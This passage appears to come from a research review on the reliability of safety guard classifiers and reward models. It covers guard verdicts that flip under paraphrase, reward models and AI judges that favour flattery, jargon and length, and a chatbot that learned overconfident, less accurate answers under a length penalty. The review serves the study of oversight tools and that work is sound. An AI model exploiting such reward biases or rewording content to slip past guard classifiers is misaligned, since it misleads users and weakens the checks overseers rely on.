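We can't compare these rates with the 1 to 4 percent from 2018. The 2018 figures are for single fixed replacements, while these rates count an answer as flipped if any of several paraphrases changes the label. If each of ten paraphrases independently had a 5 percent chance of changing the label, about 40 percent of the answers would count as flipped.

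Some flips may also come from bad paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos tested Qwen on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Of the pairs that Qwen classified as having the same meaning, people had rated only 64 percent at 4 or higher. That share exceeded 90 percent only when lower ratings also counted as a match, or when Qwen accepted so few pairs that it missed more than 93 percent of the good ones.

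The 64 percent figure probably makes the paraphrases look worse than they were, because only a quarter of the test pairs had such high ratings. Qwen accepted 57 percent of these pairs and about 10 percent of the others. If 80 percent of its own paraphrases were good and it judged them as accurately as the test pairs, 96 percent of those it accepted would be good. About a third of sets of ten would still contain at least one bad paraphrase. Qwen may also be worse at detecting errors in its own paraphrases.

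A smaller test avoids this problem by using refusals that people wrote and checked. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every version a high average score over many user prompts, between 0.959 and 0.999. Its scores were therefore stable for most combinations of prompt and refusal, but they differed sharply for a few. After at least one prompt, "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that." scored 0.96 lower than a longer refusal.

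### How many answers flipped?

The importance of a 50 percent flip rate among confidently unsafe answers depends on how many such answers there were, and Pinneri and Louizos do not report the number of answers in any of the three groups. Among all answers that scored below 0.5, the flip rates for the six guards were 59.09, 79.49, 79.66, 67.44, 59.38 and 63.64 percent. To two decimals, these match the fractions 13/22, 31/39, 47/59, 29/43, 19/32 and 7/11. Only about one in ten percentages with two decimals matches a fraction with a denominator below 60, so six matches out of six would be very unlikely if the groups were large. Each guard probably gave only a few dozen answers a score below 0.5.

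The confidently safe group must have been much larger. Granite Guardian 8B's rate of 0.06 percent requires about 1,500 answers or more, because a single flip among fewer answers would give a higher rate.

Pinneri and Louizos report an average flip rate of 44.53 percent for Llama Guard 8B. This is the unweighted average of three groups, so a handful of answers rated unsafe counts as much as all the confidently safe ones. Suppose there were 2,000 answers and the guard scored 22 of them below 0.5. At the reported rates, 13 of the 22 would flip, along with about 11 of the other 1,978 (0.54 percent), for a total of 24 flips, or 1.2 percent of all answers.

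Low-scoring answers may also have flipped often because some of their original labels were wrong. If nearly all the answers were harmless, some of the low scores were false alarms that the wording happened to trigger, and a paraphrase would often correct them. These flips would still show that the guard relies on wording. The answers have no human safety labels, so we can't tell how often this happened.

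### Why a placebo is needed

A label can change even when the wording stays the same. Some models give slightly different outputs when they process the same text twice, and an extra space may change how the tokenizer splits the text. Researchers can measure how often labels flip for such reasons by using a placebo, an edit that leaves every word as it was, such as a change of spacing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used a dummy edit for a similar purpose with detectors of machine-written text.

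Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested agent guards, which are models that check an AI agent's actions before they happen. For each general-purpose guard, rewording users' requests in English flipped at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than changing only the whitespace. The whitespace change flipped between 0 and 12.7 percent of verdicts, depending on the guard. If a rewording flips 14 percent of a guard's verdicts and the whitespace change flips 12.7 percent, only about 1.3 points are evidence of sensitivity to wording.

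The two results are compatible because in one study the guards judged the reworded text itself, while in the other only the user's request changed and the action being judged stayed the same. Pinneri and Louizos did not use a placebo, and they counted an answer as flipped after a single changed label, which makes their result more sensitive to noise. If a meaningless edit flips an answer 2 percent of the time, ten such edits will flip it at least once 18 percent of the time. Noise is unlikely to explain a drop from 0.98 to 0.41, but it could account for some of the flips among ambiguous answers, which start close to the decision boundary.

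### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. This needs no human labels. For each set of n paraphrases with scores pᵢ, the method calculates a common target p̂ and reduces the average distance from it:

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

Using the mean as the target made the guards more consistent, partly by moving them towards "safe" for everything, and lowered their accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels. The median also lowered accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos therefore based the target on the shape of the scores. They convert each score to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and check whether the values have a long tail on one side. The target is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the 75th if a few score much lower, and around the 40th otherwise.

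For example, five paraphrases might score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. The mean is 0.56, so training towards it would teach the guard to classify all five as safe, although it had rated three of them unsafe. Because the two high scores form a long upper tail, the new method trains towards the 25th percentile, 0.35, instead.

With this target, the flip rate averaged over the three groups and six guards fell from 36.1 to 14.9 percent. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five guards and fell slightly for the sixth. But greater consistency did not make every guard useful. The larger ShieldGemma's accuracy rose from 47.7 to 49.1 percent, still below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

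The results look less favourable when we convert the answers to labels using a threshold of 0.5. The table gives flip rates in percent before and after training.

| Guard model | Below 0.5, before | Below 0.5, after | 0.5 or above, before | 0.5 or above, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59.09 | 50.00 | 0.54 | 1.59 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79.49 | 36.78 | 1.29 | 2.90 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 79.66 | 65.35 | 1.48 | 2.33 |
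| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67.44 | 46.84 | 4.28 | 3.63 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.38 | 35.71 | 1.09 | 1.78 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.64 | 33.80 | 0.84 | 3.56 |

Flips became more common among safe-rated answers for five of the six guards. There are so many of these answers that the total number of flips may have increased. In the example with 2,000 answers, Llama Guard 8B had 24 flips before training and would have about 30 afterwards among the safe-rated answers alone.

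The total can increase even if the scores within each set of paraphrases move closer together, as Pinneri and Louizos report. The cautious targets may have lowered some safe scores towards 0.5, where a smaller shift can change the label.

The groups can be misleading in the other direction too. Temperature scaling, a standard way to make a model less overconfident, divides the log-odds by a number T. It can't move a score across 0.5, so it changes no labels. Yet with T = 5, the larger ShieldGemma's flip rate for ambiguous answers fell from 50 to about 3 percent. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.71 with this T, so many stable answers moved from the confidently safe group into the ambiguous one and diluted the flips there. Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge that this is only a regrouping.

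They also tested the trained guards on four styles of paraphrase absent from training, including mock legal English. Flips among ambiguous answers fell for five guards, but flips among confidently safe answers rose for three and fell for three. The training therefore carried over only partly to new styles. A placebo and a count of all flips before and after training would show more clearly how much it helped.

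### Surface features that raise a reward model's score

A reward model assigns a number to each answer, and only the difference between two numbers matters. Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer A is better than answer B is

P(A better than B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. If a surface feature adds a point to the score, a worse answer with the feature can beat a better one without it.

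*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. GPT-4o produced pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, using the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues had proposed to cancel the side effects of editing. In one example of jargon, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

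They studied four reward models built on Gemma and Llama, using 100 questions for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. With N pairs, the two measures are

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

where mᵢ is 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is the same for the human majority.

A model can have the same overall skew as people and still disagree with them on individual pairs. Suppose both prefer the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs. Miscalibration is zero if these are the same 50 pairs, and 100 percent if the model prefers the longer answer in the other 50. The reward models, for example, preferred flattering answers slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the majority on 40.6 percent of the pairs.

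Across all five features, the models disagreed with people on 39.4 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing at random. Disagreement was highest for vagueness and jargon, at over half of the pairs, and lowest for lists, at about 13 percent. The models strongly preferred lists, but so did the people, so a preference for a surface feature is not always a mistake.

The rewrites can change more than the named feature. In the published example for length, the longer answer also mentions stress hormones and recommends 30 minutes of exercise a day, which some readers may want to know. People also disagree, so even a very good model would not reach zero miscalibration against a majority of three.

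Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges that choose directly between two answers. These general-purpose models preferred the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50 percent.

### Where the preference may come from

The reward models had learned from pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these pairs. When only one answer contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time, and the equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4 percent.

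These figures are correlations, and a list or a technical term may be more common in answers that are good for other reasons. The rewritten pairs separate the feature from most of what usually comes with it. On these pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues correlated the difference in a feature between the two answers with the choice of answer. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the models' choices and −0.12 for people's. The opposite signs matter more than the sizes, because they show that on average the models favoured the features while people leaned slightly against them.

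Jargon correlated less favourably with people's choices in the rewritten pairs than in the training pairs. One possible reason is that technical terms often accompany expertise, which people value. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another reason, that people notice a feature more when everything else stays the same. In either case, a reward model can learn from the training pairs that jargon is good, and then favour it where it adds nothing.

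To make reward models rely less on such features, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. That answer kept its rejected label, so the model learned that the feature does not make an answer better. After further training on these pairs, average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

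The improvement came mainly from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose for lists (from 12.6 to 17.3 percent) and flattery (from 40.6 to 44.4 percent). Chance could explain changes of this size with 100 pairs, but Bharadwaj and colleagues think the training overcorrected. That is plausible for lists, since the extra pairs train the model to reject a format that people often like.

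### Letting a language model suggest the features

All five features were on a list chosen in advance, so this method can't find a preference that nobody suspected. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a language model to suggest features. The model receives two answers to the same prompt and describes what might have earned one the higher reward. Another model then adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the description is right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall.

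Requiring both changes guards against effects of the rewriting itself. If rewriting improves the grammar and so raises every score, adding a feature will appear to help even when the feature is irrelevant. But removing the feature will also raise the score, so the description will fail.

He and colleagues trained the explainer further on successful and failed descriptions. Between 38 and 48 percent of its descriptions then passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35 to 38 percent for GPT-4o without this training. More than half still failed even after this training, so a plausible account of why one answer scored higher is weak evidence until someone has tested it.

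Many of the successful descriptions concern real quality. When a user asked why cattle can fly, adding a direct "No" at the start of a muddled answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Others look less justified. From 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences:

- padding that repeats the same content
- formal or technical polish
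- repeating details from the user's question
- mentioning related uses that nobody asked about
- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

They then trained the reward model on pairs in which the rejected answer had one of these features. Its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to misleading features, rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead raised it to 76.2 percent, so about 6 of the 8.5 points may have come from extra training of any kind rather than from the chosen features.

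### What about function words?

Most of this recent evidence concerns whole paraphrases, length, style and format. The example closest to the 2018 edits comes from He and colleagues, who illustrate assertive wording by changing the auxiliary verb in "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to make "You should expect around 70% accuracy". They give no reward scores, so the example does not show that a reward model responds to this word. Even a difference in score might be reasonable, because "should" sounds more certain than "can".

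The results for longer edits can't settle whether function words alone affect these models. A paraphrase usually changes content words, word order and length along with the function words, and any of these changes could flip the label. A guard model unaffected by "this" and "that" could still react to a more formal refusal. A model could also be stable on average under paraphrase while a few function words have small, consistent effects.

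A simple, direct test would be to take several thousand answers, replace "it is" with "it's" or "this" with "that" wherever the meaning allows, and record the scores of a guard or reward model. Changing only the spacing would serve as a control.

### When one bias gives way to another

Length is the best-known bias of reward models, and simple methods can counter it without retraining. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares two of these with a new method. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character. A regression method estimates how much of the score depends on length and subtracts that. The new method finds neurons whose activity correlates with length, paragraph breaks, word overlap, exclamation marks or bold text, and holds each neuron's activity at its median value.

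The regression method had its largest effect on a reward model called FsfairX. Accuracy rose from 49.8 to 80.1 percent on test pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 88.4 to 59.6 percent on pairs where the better answer did. Overall accuracy stayed at about 71 percent, so the correction mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another.

Fixing the neurons avoided that trade-off but barely helped FsfairX on these tests. On RewardBench pairs with a shorter correct answer, accuracy rose only from 77.9 to 78.0 percent, compared with 85.1 percent with the length penalty. Shinoda and colleagues selected the neurons by correlation, so they may not be the ones through which length affects the score.

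Such tests use a fixed set of answers. In chatbot training, however, the chatbot writes new answers and learns to produce whatever scores well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that removing one bias can then make the chatbot exploit another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, with the reward

reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens)/100

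and repeated the training four times for each of three values of λ. With λ = 8, every 100 tokens cost 8 points.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the chatbot became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

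Lamparth and colleagues explain that expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it. Reward models also tend to score confident wording highly. This fits the rise in confidence, but the fall in accuracy may have a different cause, because a shorter answer leaves less room to work towards the right fact. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or does harm. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The reason is that the result also depends on the chatbot before training. In a standard model of this training, the new probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to

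π₀(y | x) · e^(R(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is its probability before training, R is the reward and β controls how far the chatbot may move from its starting point.

Suppose a chatbot can give either a cautious or an overconfident answer, and the overconfident one scores 2β higher after a length correction. Training then multiplies the odds of the overconfident answer by e², or about 7.4. A chatbot that gave this answer 10 percent of the time before training will give it 45 percent of the time afterward, while one that started at 1 percent will reach only 7 percent. The reward model and its benchmark results are the same in both cases.

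This is a limitation of the repairs by Bharadwaj and colleagues and by He and colleagues, who tested their reward models on fixed pairs of answers. Shinoda and colleagues did train chatbots with their corrected reward models and found that the chatbots' answers usually won more comparisons, but they did not measure confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without another taking its place. They recommend training at least two different chatbots with the corrected reward model, then measuring the quality, length, confidence and flattery of their answers. This can only rule out a shift to the features being measured.
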